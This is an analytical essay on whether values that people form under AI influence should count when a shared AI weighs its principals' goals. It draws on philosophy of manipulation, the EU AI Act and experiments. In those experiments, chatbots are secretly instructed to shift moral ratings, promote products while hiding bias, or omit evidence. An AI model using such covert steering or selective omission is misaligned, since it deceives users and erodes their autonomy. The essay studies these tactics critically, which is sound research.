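Medical ethics suggests why a value clearly produced by manipulation might not count, even though the person now holds it. Most medical ethicists think that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent. If a surgeon gets a signature by exaggerating the dangers of every alternative, the signature doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate, even if the operation would help and the patient is content with the decision. Noggle describes a similar worry about democracies, that manipulation appears to undermine the consent their legitimacy depends on.

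When a principal's seat moves, her change of value acts somewhat like a signature, authorising a shared AI to give her new goal more weight and other people's goals less. If someone else secretly arranged the change, that person has in effect used her authority, and the parliament can decline to act on the change. Her seat then stays with growth, as if she had never given a new answer.

One practical advantage of this reasoning is that the parliament doesn't have to tell Group 2's members that their love of the river isn't really theirs. It can be fully their own, as Frankfurt would insist, without changing their seat allocation.

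The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away autonomy. A manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice, and courtship would be poorer without some artful self-presentation. One reply is that even when people make their own choices, false information makes it harder for them to achieve what they have autonomously chosen to pursue. Even if Buss is right and the six have no complaint, the supporters of growth, who stand to lose the seats, still have one.

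The analogy with consent weakens as time passes. People usually consent on one occasion for one purpose, and if the consent was flawed, the doctor can explain the facts properly and ask again before operating. A value held for ten years is not much like that. Suppose a member of Group 2 joins a river trust, learns to test water, makes friends there and reads the case for growth along the way. The adviser explains why she went to the first meeting, but by the tenth year the manipulation may be only a small part of the reason she still goes.

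Cancelling a patient's consent also restores the earlier situation, because the operation doesn't go ahead, but refusing to count a changed value doesn't bring back the old one. If the six never return to valuing growth, their seats will go on representing a goal that none of them holds, which may be tolerable for a year but absurd after thirty. The medical case suggests a fairer rule, under which manipulation suspends a change of weight until the person can reconsider the matter with the relevant facts. Suspension clearly still makes sense for Group 2, because the change is less than a year old and its members still don't know about the instructions.

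### The European Union's line

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, which *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes as non-binding. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The additions concern child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. The amending text (Council of the European Union, 2026) does not change the clause on manipulation.

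The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions that must all hold for that clause to apply. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and the guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

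The word "effect" addresses the problem of missing intentions. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and legislators widened it during the negotiations. The word "purposefully" does not bring back a requirement of intention, because the guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields reports, apply it to techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or that "objectively aim" to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the provider must also have taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. A company that trained an adviser on conversation length and never checked how else this affected users would find that defence hard to use.

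The law resembles several of the philosophical accounts. The subliminal techniques it covers bypass conscious thought, and the guidelines include techniques that affect how people form values and opinions, as well as how they make decisions. The deceptive techniques it covers are a kind of trickery. The law also protects people who notice a technique but can't resist it, so the influence doesn't have to be secret. An appeal to emotion counts as lawful persuasion if it is open and accurate.

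Group 2's adviser probably meets the conditions about technique. Its purpose was secret, it left out evidence, and its users could not make an informed decision. The condition about harm is much harder to meet. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and coming to care about conservation is none of these. Harm to other people counts too, so a builder who lost a contract after the seats moved might have an argument, but the builder would have to trace the loss to six people's conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes, in a comparison with data protection law, that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without harming them significantly.

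So the adviser could be lawful in Europe and still be something that should not determine who controls a shared AI. The harm condition makes sense in a law that takes products off the market, but declining to move a seat is a far milder measure. When deciding whether to move seats, a parliament could use the "objective or effect" test without requiring proof of harm. Under that rule, Group 2's six seats would stay with growth for now, as would the seats in the varied case if the training had impaired people's judgement in the same way.

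## Can a person's own reflection test a value that AI helped to form?

If a parliament suspends the changes in Group 2, it will eventually have to ask the six members to think again. Both the endorsement account and Christman's test of non-alienation would give their answer great weight. But the six spent months thinking about the river with an adviser that chose which facts and questions to raise. If those conversations changed how they judge such matters as well as what they value, their approval may only reflect the same influence.

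Suppose a hundred people came to value conservation through their own enquiries, and a secretly instructed adviser steered another hundred to it. If 95 of the first group and 60 of the second endorse the value on reflection, endorsement is some evidence of a sound history. But if the adviser also changed how people reflect, perhaps 95 of the second group would endorse it too, and endorsement would no longer help to tell the groups apart. The difficulty is with members who endorse the value, because the seat of a member who rejects it goes back to growth on either account.

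Reflection can be a useful test even though everyone's standards come from somewhere. An auditor must have learned accounting from someone, and this is a problem only if she learned it from the company whose books she is checking. The six can likewise use standards they got from parents and teachers to test what the adviser taught them, though standards they got from the adviser would be a poor test.

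### Who can say what she would think?

Under the endorsement account, a principal actually reflects on her value and gives an answer. Christman's test instead relies on hypothetical, undistorted reflection, so someone has to judge what she would have concluded without the adviser's influence.

The parliament can tell her the history and ask her, but she can only reflect with the mind she has now, so the hypothetical test becomes an actual one. Christman also raises the worry that a test based on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A spouse or an old friend might judge some points better than she can, but a panel of other principals would have their own seats at stake.

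An AI system that had read years of a principal's messages might predict what she would think after learning an unwelcome fact about her past. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), researchers showed people AI-generated portraits of their values and compared these with the people's own ratings. The rank correlation was about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order, and 64 per cent of the predictions came within one point. Some of the mismatch came from the ratings, as one participant realised that she had misread survey questions the AI had interpreted correctly. But the system was predicting values people already held. Predicting how someone would respond to the unwelcome fact is harder, and nobody could check the answer. Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, so a principal who saw such a portrait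 might well adopt it.

### Five minutes with a secretly instructed chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues in Hong Kong, describes an experiment that resembles Group 2's history on a small scale. Fifty-three young adults read eight short scenes of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the scenes, for five minutes each, with a chatbot secretly instructed to move their rating. After each of the other four, they chatted with a neutral bot about topics such as cats and dogs. They rated each scene again after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenes once more about two weeks later.

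The chatbot pushed for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. The researchers told it to take a neutral tone and never reveal the direction, and they described its goal as making the rating "more justified and more reflective". It was to make people stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, or more lenient by bringing up motives and the pressures of the situation. These are all reasonable things to think about, and participants were reflecting throughout, but the chatbot steered them by selecting which considerations to raise.

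| Condition | People | Mean rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the first row because the others had rated none of their four scenes low enough. Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of how much scores vary, and by convention a value over 0.8 is large. It was about 1.6 straight after the push towards strictness and above 2 at two weeks. For leniency it was 0.83 and then 1.05. But the push towards leniency moved the average by only half a point on a nine-point scale, and neither average crossed the midpoint. People came to think an act somewhat more or less wrong, whereas Group 2's members changed sides. The ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken straight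 after the chat, although the paper describes the effect as strengthening over that time. The chats also had little consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. They infer this from ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were, which did not differ significantly. But someone can find a chatbot likeable and convincing and still notice that it is steering her, and the researchers do not report asking about that directly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did ask directly in a different setting, with a similar result. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some with help from a chatbot instructed to promote certain titles. Only 22 per cent of those who faced this persuasion said they had noticed any bias, and only 15 per cent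 did when the chatbot was also told to hide it.

Another difficulty is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and chance alone would tend to move them the same way. Someone who rates a scene 8 may be in a harsh mood and would probably give a lower number on another day, an effect called regression to the mean. To check for this, Teng and colleagues divided the neutral-chat scenes into those that people had first rated above 5 and those below. Straight after the chat, neither set of ratings had moved significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot targeted had. That is good evidence of a real immediate effect, although some people may have repeated a number they remembered from before their five-minute chat about cats and dogs.

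The two-week result is less clear. By then the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude from this that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, so part of the lower rating at two weeks would probably have appeared without any persuasion.

### When the standards change too

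Assigning the direction at random avoids this problem. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two randomly assigned chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, as deontologists do, and the other from the best overall outcome, as utilitarians do. The two groups started out alike. Straight after the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, without further contact with the chatbots, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

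These are differences in how people judge, and they can carry over to new questions. In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, talking to the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules. The researchers linked this statistically to a lower intention to vote for each of eleven new policies, from mandatory vaccination to compulsory military service. The chatbot had made no case against the policies. (The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what a policy will do.)

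Lyu and colleagues infer from the two-week result that people internalised the arguments rather than just going along with the chatbot. They may be right, but this does little to support using reflection as a test, because a principal who has internalised a new standard will apply it when she reviews her values and will tend to approve of the ones that fit it.

### Asking an AI what to value

In these experiments, researchers set out to influence people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary use. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025.

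They call a value judgement inauthentic if it is untrue to the person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In their example, which could almost describe one of the hundred principals, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She thinks the forest matters, but while talking with an AI she comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. Her judgement no longer reflects what matters to her, even though she has the facts right.

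This definition works well for a single decision that can be compared with settled values. It is harder to apply to someone whose values have changed. If an assessor compared the person's new judgement with her old values, every change would have to be called inauthentic. If the assessor used her new values instead, the assessment would rely on values the AI may have helped to form.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to an inauthentic judgement. The potential is mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values, moderate if she regularly treats it as a judge of right and wrong, and severe if she systematically hands over her moral judgement to it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts the rates at about 1 in 70 conversations for mild potential, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for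 severe. A Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Users with moderate or severe potential nearly always asked for the verdicts themselves, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom disputed the answer. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The influence may have produced some of this approval, but people may also like clear answers, and many of these answers may have been good.

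The researchers describe about 50cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to partners or relatives, and later expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Evidently, reflection can still work after heavy reliance on an AI. But these people regretted an action, often after it had led to a quarrel or a rejection, and a change of value may never produce an event that prompts second thoughts. People who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement mostly went on believing them, and they rated those conversations above average.

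Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed inauthentic value judgements in their main sample. They caution that their method detects a case only when the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the method would miss any influence that had also shaped the user's reflection.

### Disclosing the history and asking again

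The parliament could tell Group 2's members about the secret instructions, show them the evidence that the adviser left out, and ask what they now value. If a member returns to growth, her new value probably depended on her not knowing these things. If she keeps the new value, she may have found good reasons for it, or the adviser may have changed what she counts as a good reason. Suppose four of the six members keep it. Those four seats and Group 1's eight would bring conservation to 52 even if none of Group 3's changes counted, so the parliament can't ignore the ambiguity.

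Salvi and colleagues tried something similar with their book buyers. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61 per cent chose a promoted title, compared with 22 per cent of those using an ordinary search page that placed promoted titles near the top. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers next revealed which titles they had promoted and let everyone choose again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept the book did so again.

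One explanation is that they had come to like the book. But the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would have picked without the chatbot, so asking whether they were content with their choice could not show what else they might have wanted. A parliament should therefore give Group 2's members the best case for growth and ask them to weigh growth against the river, which is a harder test than asking whether they still care about the river.

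Disclosure may work better when it comes earlier. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels in the chat that named the manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained the aim behind them. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent before a conversation also reduces persuasion, although warnings did not protect people using a biased writing assistant.

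These experiments differ too much in subject to isolate the effect of timing, but timing probably matters. Someone who learns of a tactic while it is in use can discount the message at once, whereas a member of Group 2 who learns of it months later would have to work out which of hundreds of half-remembered messages had affected her.

Disclosure can also change the evidence it is supposed to produce. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies to users in stages during interviews, so as to record how they understood the conversations before knowledge of the strategies affected their memories. A parliament could similarly record each member's reasons before disclosure, then check which ones still hold afterwards. If a member says that a planned factory would poison the river, she loses that reason when a report the adviser withheld shows it wouldn't, but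 the report makes no difference if her reason is that she loves walking there in the morning. It would be sensible to ask again once any anger has passed, because people may disown a value to spite whoever gave it to them.

### A period without AI

Waiting filters out influences that fade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. Before writing one piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about their dilemma.

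Immediately after talking with an AI, people gave more priority to personal interests than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did in the same session without AI. A parliament that polled its principals just after they had consulted an AI might therefore record priorities that would soon fade. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation or some time after it.

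A break does much less to remove influence that lasts. Lyu and colleagues' two groups still differed after two weeks away from one chatbot, though they may still have used other AI. Lasting through a break also doesn't prove that a value is a person's own, since sound teaching and successful indoctrination can both stay with someone for life. A complete break could even make reflection harder, because the members might need an AI search tool or translation to find evidence that the adviser left out. Without AI, they would have to reflect on whatever the adviser had already told them.

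### Second opinions from machines and people

Another AI system could look for what the first one omitted, but its usefulness depends on how independent its errors are from the first system's. Suppose each of three systems has a 30 per cent chance of missing a slant in the evidence. All three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their failures are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always fail together.

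Rahman and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect AI systems to share blind spots. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from different companies, but they moved people's priorities in almost the same direction. The researchers suspect that companies build these systems with a common cultural leaning, but did not test this. Participants' opinions of the three systems did not detectably predict whose priorities would shift, so asking users whether an AI seems fair is unlikely to reveal the problem.

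A parliament might do better with two systems that have known and opposite leanings, one arguing for growth and the other for conservation. If a member kept her value after hearing both, that would at least show that it did not depend on which case she heard last. But she would still be judging both cases by whatever standards she got from the first adviser.

Old friends can remind her how she used to think, which a new AI system probably can't do. A friend might point out that she once argued the opposite, and why, or that she now dismisses arguments she used to take seriously. But people tend to adopt the opinions of those around them. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which this conformity lasted no more than three days, so a parliament could wait a week after a discussion before asking for a final answer.

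It also matters whom she talks to. If Group 2's six members talked only to one another, they couldn't fill the gaps in their evidence, because they all have the same ones. Supporters of growth could fill those gaps but would have a stake in the result. None of the experiments described here tested human discussion as a check on AI influence, so the only reason to expect it to work is that it seems plausible.

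### An experiment with known histories

These repairs are hard to compare because nobody knows what Group 2's members would value after perfect reflection. An experiment could avoid this problem by exposing similar people to opposing influences. Researchers would pick a local planning question and randomly assign each participant one of three AI advisers. One would have secret instructions to favour growth, another would have secret instructions to favour conservation, and the third would openly present both sides. Some weeks later, they would randomly assign people within each group to disclosure, a break from AI, independently built systems, human discussion, or no intervention.

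Since the two secretly steered groups were alike at the start, any systematic difference between them must come from the instructions. If G₀ is the gap in their average support for conservation straight after the advice, and G₁ is the gap after a repair, the share of the influence that survives is G₁/G₀. A share near 0 would mean that people's answers no longer depended much on which adviser they got, while a share near 1 would mean that the repair had mostly let them confirm what the adviser taught them. As a rough guide to what waiting two weeks achieves, Lyu and colleagues' figures give surviving shares of 0.53/0.90, or about 0.59, for the leaning towards rules and 0.73/0.98, or about 0.74, for the leaning towards outcomes.

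A small surviving share would not be enough to recommend a repair, because three AI systems with a common lean could bring the two groups together by pushing everybody towards the same new bias. The group with the open adviser provides a check, since a good repair should move the steered groups towards it and leave its views mostly unchanged. Researchers could also vary the AI systems and discussion partners to see whether the point where people converge changes too.

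If disclosure closed most of the gap, a parliament would have good reason to trust what people like Group 2's members conclude after hearing the full history. If nothing closed it, even their most careful endorsement would depend partly on which instructions somebody had given, and the parliament would need other evidence before moving their seats. Either result would be an average, so it could not identify which of the six had thought the matter through. It would be wrong for researchers to spend a year secretly changing what people care about most, so a real trial would have to use minor questions and short periods. A value that someone has held for years may be much harder to dislodge.

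## Can open and well-argued influence be illegitimate?

Group 1's eight changes have looked sound on every account so far, because the AI declared its purpose and argued both sides. The case is harder to judge if some details differ. The AI might say nothing false but leave out facts that it expects people to misread. The company behind it might sell river-monitoring equipment and profit when people come to care about rivers. Or the same AI might talk to all hundred principals in the same week. In each version people still hear real reasons and think them over, so objections to hypnosis, lies or secret instructions don't apply.

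### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the view, held by many philosophers, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the capacities people use to weigh reasons. In one of the paper's cases, Jacques believes in God, and also believes that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit Jacques's money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself.

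James did not frighten Jacques or exploit a bias. If the purpose of reasoning is to help a person act on his own beliefs and aims, Jacques's reasoning worked properly, yet James seems to have manipulated him. A defender of the standard view can answer that reasoning has a wider purpose, which is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do. Jacques was arguably wrong to think a godless life not worth living, and James exploited that mistake. Gorin accepts that James subverted Jacques's reason in this wider sense, so the case refutes the standard view only if reasoning has the narrower purpose.

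Gorin therefore adds two cases in which the reasons are good by any standard. In one, a speaker plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving the listener sensible advice and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which she knows will not win her the election. She adopts popular policies on everything else, argues for them persuasively and wins. Those policies may even be the right ones. Gorin thinks the speaker and Green both manipulate people, because they choose reasons for their effect and don't care whether the reasons are any good.

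This seems right about the speaker and Green, but it settles less about the beliefs their listeners formed. Someone who took the speaker's sound advice about a mortgage still has good grounds for following it. If he ever reads the speaker's diary, he should reconsider his trust in the speaker. Green's voters can keep their opinions about schools and regret their votes. The speaker and Green both used good reasons on one subject to win trust or votes that those reasons did not support.

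A parliament could look for the same pattern. Suppose an AI gives a principal excellent help with her taxes for a year and then remarks that conservation matters more than growth. If she changes her mind because of that remark, she was persuaded by the quality of the tax advice, which has no bearing on conservation. Group 1's AI, by contrast, argued about growth and the river, the same subjects on which its users changed their minds.

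Gorin also denies that manipulation is always wrong. A doctor might word the odds of a treatment so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice she would make when well. Gorin calls this manipulation and sees nothing wrong with it, partly because the depression makes the patient less able to respond to reasons.

### Leaving out what might mislead

An honest persuader can also keep quiet about something. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be mistaken, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

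- The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
- She believes that the claim is true and that reason supports it.
- She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Something similar could happen in Group 1. Suppose surveyors find more fish downstream of the town's only factory than upstream. The AI's best explanation is that the factory's warm waste water attracts fish in winter, but it predicts that many people would conclude that factories are good for fish. If the AI promised to argue both sides and leaves out the survey result for this reason, it fits Breakey's description, at least if an AI can have such reasons or its designers chose the policy.

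Whether leaving out evidence is rational manipulation depends largely on what the listener expects. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson is there to sell. An AI that introduced itself as an advocate for conservation could therefore omit the fish without rationally manipulating anyone. A persuader who is short of time may also be excused for giving only her best points, but Breakey thinks this excuse weakens in long or repeated discussions. It would hardly apply to an AI that has talked to someone for months.

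Expectations are often unclear. Breakey gives the example of a person who needs a car and whose best friend sells cars. The buyer may expect the friend to be frank despite the job. People who use one assistant for recipes, letters and worries about their children may be in a similar position. They could easily still expect it to be frank after a notice on the first screen has told them that it favours conservation.

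Breakey objects to rational manipulation because it works only while the other person is unaware of it, so it is hard to suppose that he consents. The persuader also decides for him what he is fit to hear. She may be wrong about which evidence is misleading, and he cannot correct her if she withholds it. The result is also fragile, because he may later come across the missing fact and not know how to answer it. Breakey worries more when a state does this, because officials who start by suppressing falsehoods may go on to suppress truths they consider misleading, and then truths they find inconvenient. An AI that helps to govern people as well as advise them raises much the same worry.

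Breakey argues that Bob has no reason to look things up, because persuaders usually present themselves as giving the whole story. This is a reply to the objection that adults are responsible for their own beliefs and that Bob is free to check. A lie, after all, is wrong even when the victim could have checked it. If Bob already knows the facts, though, Anna does not manipulate him by failing to repeat them.

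### Whose reasons are they?

Someone who wants to count all eight changes can say that a value a person reaches through sound reasons is her own, whatever the speaker wanted. In the version where the company sells river-monitoring equipment, its profits seem irrelevant if a member can explain to a stranger why the river matters, and her explanation holds up without any mention of the AI. James's motive was vile, but his arguments about God were as strong as they would have been from a disinterested philosopher.

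This is a good reply to a complaint about motives, but only for reasons a person can assess for herself. If the AI argues that wetlands prevent floods, a member can follow the argument but has to take the flood figures on trust, so it matters that the company gains from her believing them. The reply is also weak against omissions, because a person can correctly weigh everything she has heard and still go wrong if something relevant was left out.

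### From the conversation to the influencer's power

In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett (2014) argues that people are autonomous to the extent that it would be hard for others to impose their will on them. Autonomy then depends on what an influencer could do rather than on what it did.

Garnett distinguishes two ways one person can subject another to his will. He can change her options, for example with a threat that leaves her no reasonable way to refuse. Or he can deliberately change her preferences in a way she would not endorse if she knew what he was trying to do. Her endorsement doesn't count if it comes from earlier subjection. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but she would be if the hypnotist slipped in a desire to buy the hypnotist's book.

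Rational persuasion is usually harmless on this account, because people are generally happy for others to offer them good reasons. Garnett allows an exception for a parent who does not want to be convinced that their missing child is probably dead. Anyone who convinces the parent anyway subjects them to a foreign will, however good the evidence is. Group 1's members knew what their AI was for and kept talking to it, so its influence on them is acceptable on this account. But they might not have endorsed a plan to keep the fish survey from them.

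But a person can lack autonomy even if nobody is currently controlling her. A slave whose owner leaves him alone is still in the owner's power, and an easily manipulated person who never meets a manipulator has avoided manipulation only by luck. For Group 1, we therefore need to ask what the company could have done. If it could reverse the AI's leaning with one instruction that nobody else would see, and the members had no other source of advice, they would be easy to control even though every conversation so far had been honest.

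Garnett names several things that make people harder to subject to control, including legal protection, confidence in one's own judgement and a habit of critical reflection. Garnett illustrates the last by comparing a school that drills its pupils in fixed beliefs with one that also teaches them to question what they learn. The second school's pupils revise their beliefs in ways their teachers could not predict, so the teachers have less control over the adults those pupils become. This suggests that a parliament could look at how much people's conclusions vary after they talk with an AI. If some people move to conservation, some return to growth and one arrives at a plan that nobody had proposed, the AI's maker probably has less control over them than if everybody reaches the same conclusion.

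Garnett's account is a poor basis for deciding about individual seats because it describes whole people, not particular values. Garnett did not design it for that, and says it isn't meant to tell us how far democratic procedures combine autonomous preferences. Even a person who is hard to manipulate can be manipulated once, and someone easily led can still think a particular question through well. If the parliament ignored everyone who is easily influenced, the least confident and least protected principals would lose their say first. The account is more useful for deciding what safeguards the principals should demand before they let an AI advise them.

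Measuring power person by person can also understate the power of an AI that talks to everyone. Suppose it raises each of the 60 growth supporters' chance of switching to conservation by 20 percentage points. Its power over any one of them is slight, and most will still support growth, but on average twelve will switch, enough to give conservation a majority of 52 to 48. If the 60 had consulted 60 separate advisers, with equally strong leanings in both directions, the effects would largely have cancelled out. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern about many people using one biased model.

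### Influence that nobody intended

An AI can move people in a particular direction even if neither it nor its maker has an opinion. The three chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were instructed not to recommend anything, yet talking to them briefly shifted people's priorities towards personal interests. One of the dilemmas they discussed was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner prefers to live.

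The researchers measured "personal focus" by how much more people cared about values such as achievement, status and independence than about tradition, security and the welfare of others. The average participant began on the social side of the scale, but after the conversation all three chatbot groups were on the personal side. They moved further than people who had only read an AI-written text, by 0.37 standard deviations with Gemini, 0.46 with Claude and 0.51 with ChatGPT. Almost all of this came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others.

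Because the shift had almost disappeared by the next task, it is weak evidence that one conversation changes anyone's lasting values. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues leave open whether such shifts accumulate when people consult an AI every day, which is what a parliament would most need to know.

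### Suggestions and warnings

Writing assistants can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey.

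*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two further experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant offered slanted ways to finish their sentences. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards it. Suggestions from the interactive assistant had more effect than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text.

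Warnings did not reduce the effect, and most participants were unaware of it. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three-quarters found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The labels Smith and colleagues tested worked better, perhaps because a general warning doesn't tell people which thoughts to discount. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence has still had to consider it.

### Do more tactics mean more change?

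*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement before and after either reading a set of cards or talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The cards and the AI both favoured one side. The researchers gave the AI a hidden goal in every conversation, but told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

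| Subject | Strengthening a view | Reversing a view |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | The same |
| Investment | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did best | Both beat the cards, with no significant difference between them |
| Health | The version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards | The manipulative version did best |

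The researchers counted tactics only in the conversations about public policy. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt or other manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the other version's, but there was no detectable difference in how many people changed their views. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged outsiders. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used these tactics more with people who were already resisting.

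Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar disconnect in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study in which 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful. Ratings from existing methods for detecting manipulation did not track how much people's beliefs changed. Language models that predicted these changes directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Such predictions could help an auditor, but they could equally help a company find people whose beliefs it can change, which is the kind of power that matters on Garnett's account.

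Akbulut and colleagues summarise large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies mattered more for persuasion than tailoring them to the reader or using a bigger model. Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

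This is good news for anyone who feared that AI would persuade people mainly by exploiting their weaknesses. It also makes Breakey's problem more pressing, because an AI can give twenty true facts and leave out the one that would have changed the listener's mind. A parliament that searched transcripts for threats and guilt trips would probably miss much of the influence that matters, and it could not infer from a large change that somebody had cheated.

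### What disclosure, balance and lack of intent contribute

Disclosure mainly answers the objection about consent. A principal who knows she is listening to an advocate can decide whether to keep listening, and can look for the other side elsewhere. But the disclosure has to cover the relevant facts. If the company reveals only that it sells monitoring equipment, nobody learns about the missing fish survey. The results with writing assistants are also a reason not to rely on disclosure to make a slanted AI less persuasive.

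Balance matters more when the parliament reweights the target, because the growth supporters who could lose influence can reasonably ask whether their case was fairly presented. Balance is also hard to judge, since Rahman and colleagues' chatbots took no side and still moved people in one direction, and most users of a biased writing assistant saw nothing wrong with it. The principals should not leave the judgement to the AI's maker or rely on users' impressions. Growth supporters could write the case for growth themselves and search the AI's records for omissions.

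Lack of intent contributes least. It counts in the company's favour that nobody used the principals for their own ends. But a member who never heard about the fish has the same gap in her evidence whether the AI withheld the survey or had never come across it. Similarly, the company's wish for profit is a reason to inspect what the AI said, but not to reject what people concluded from it.

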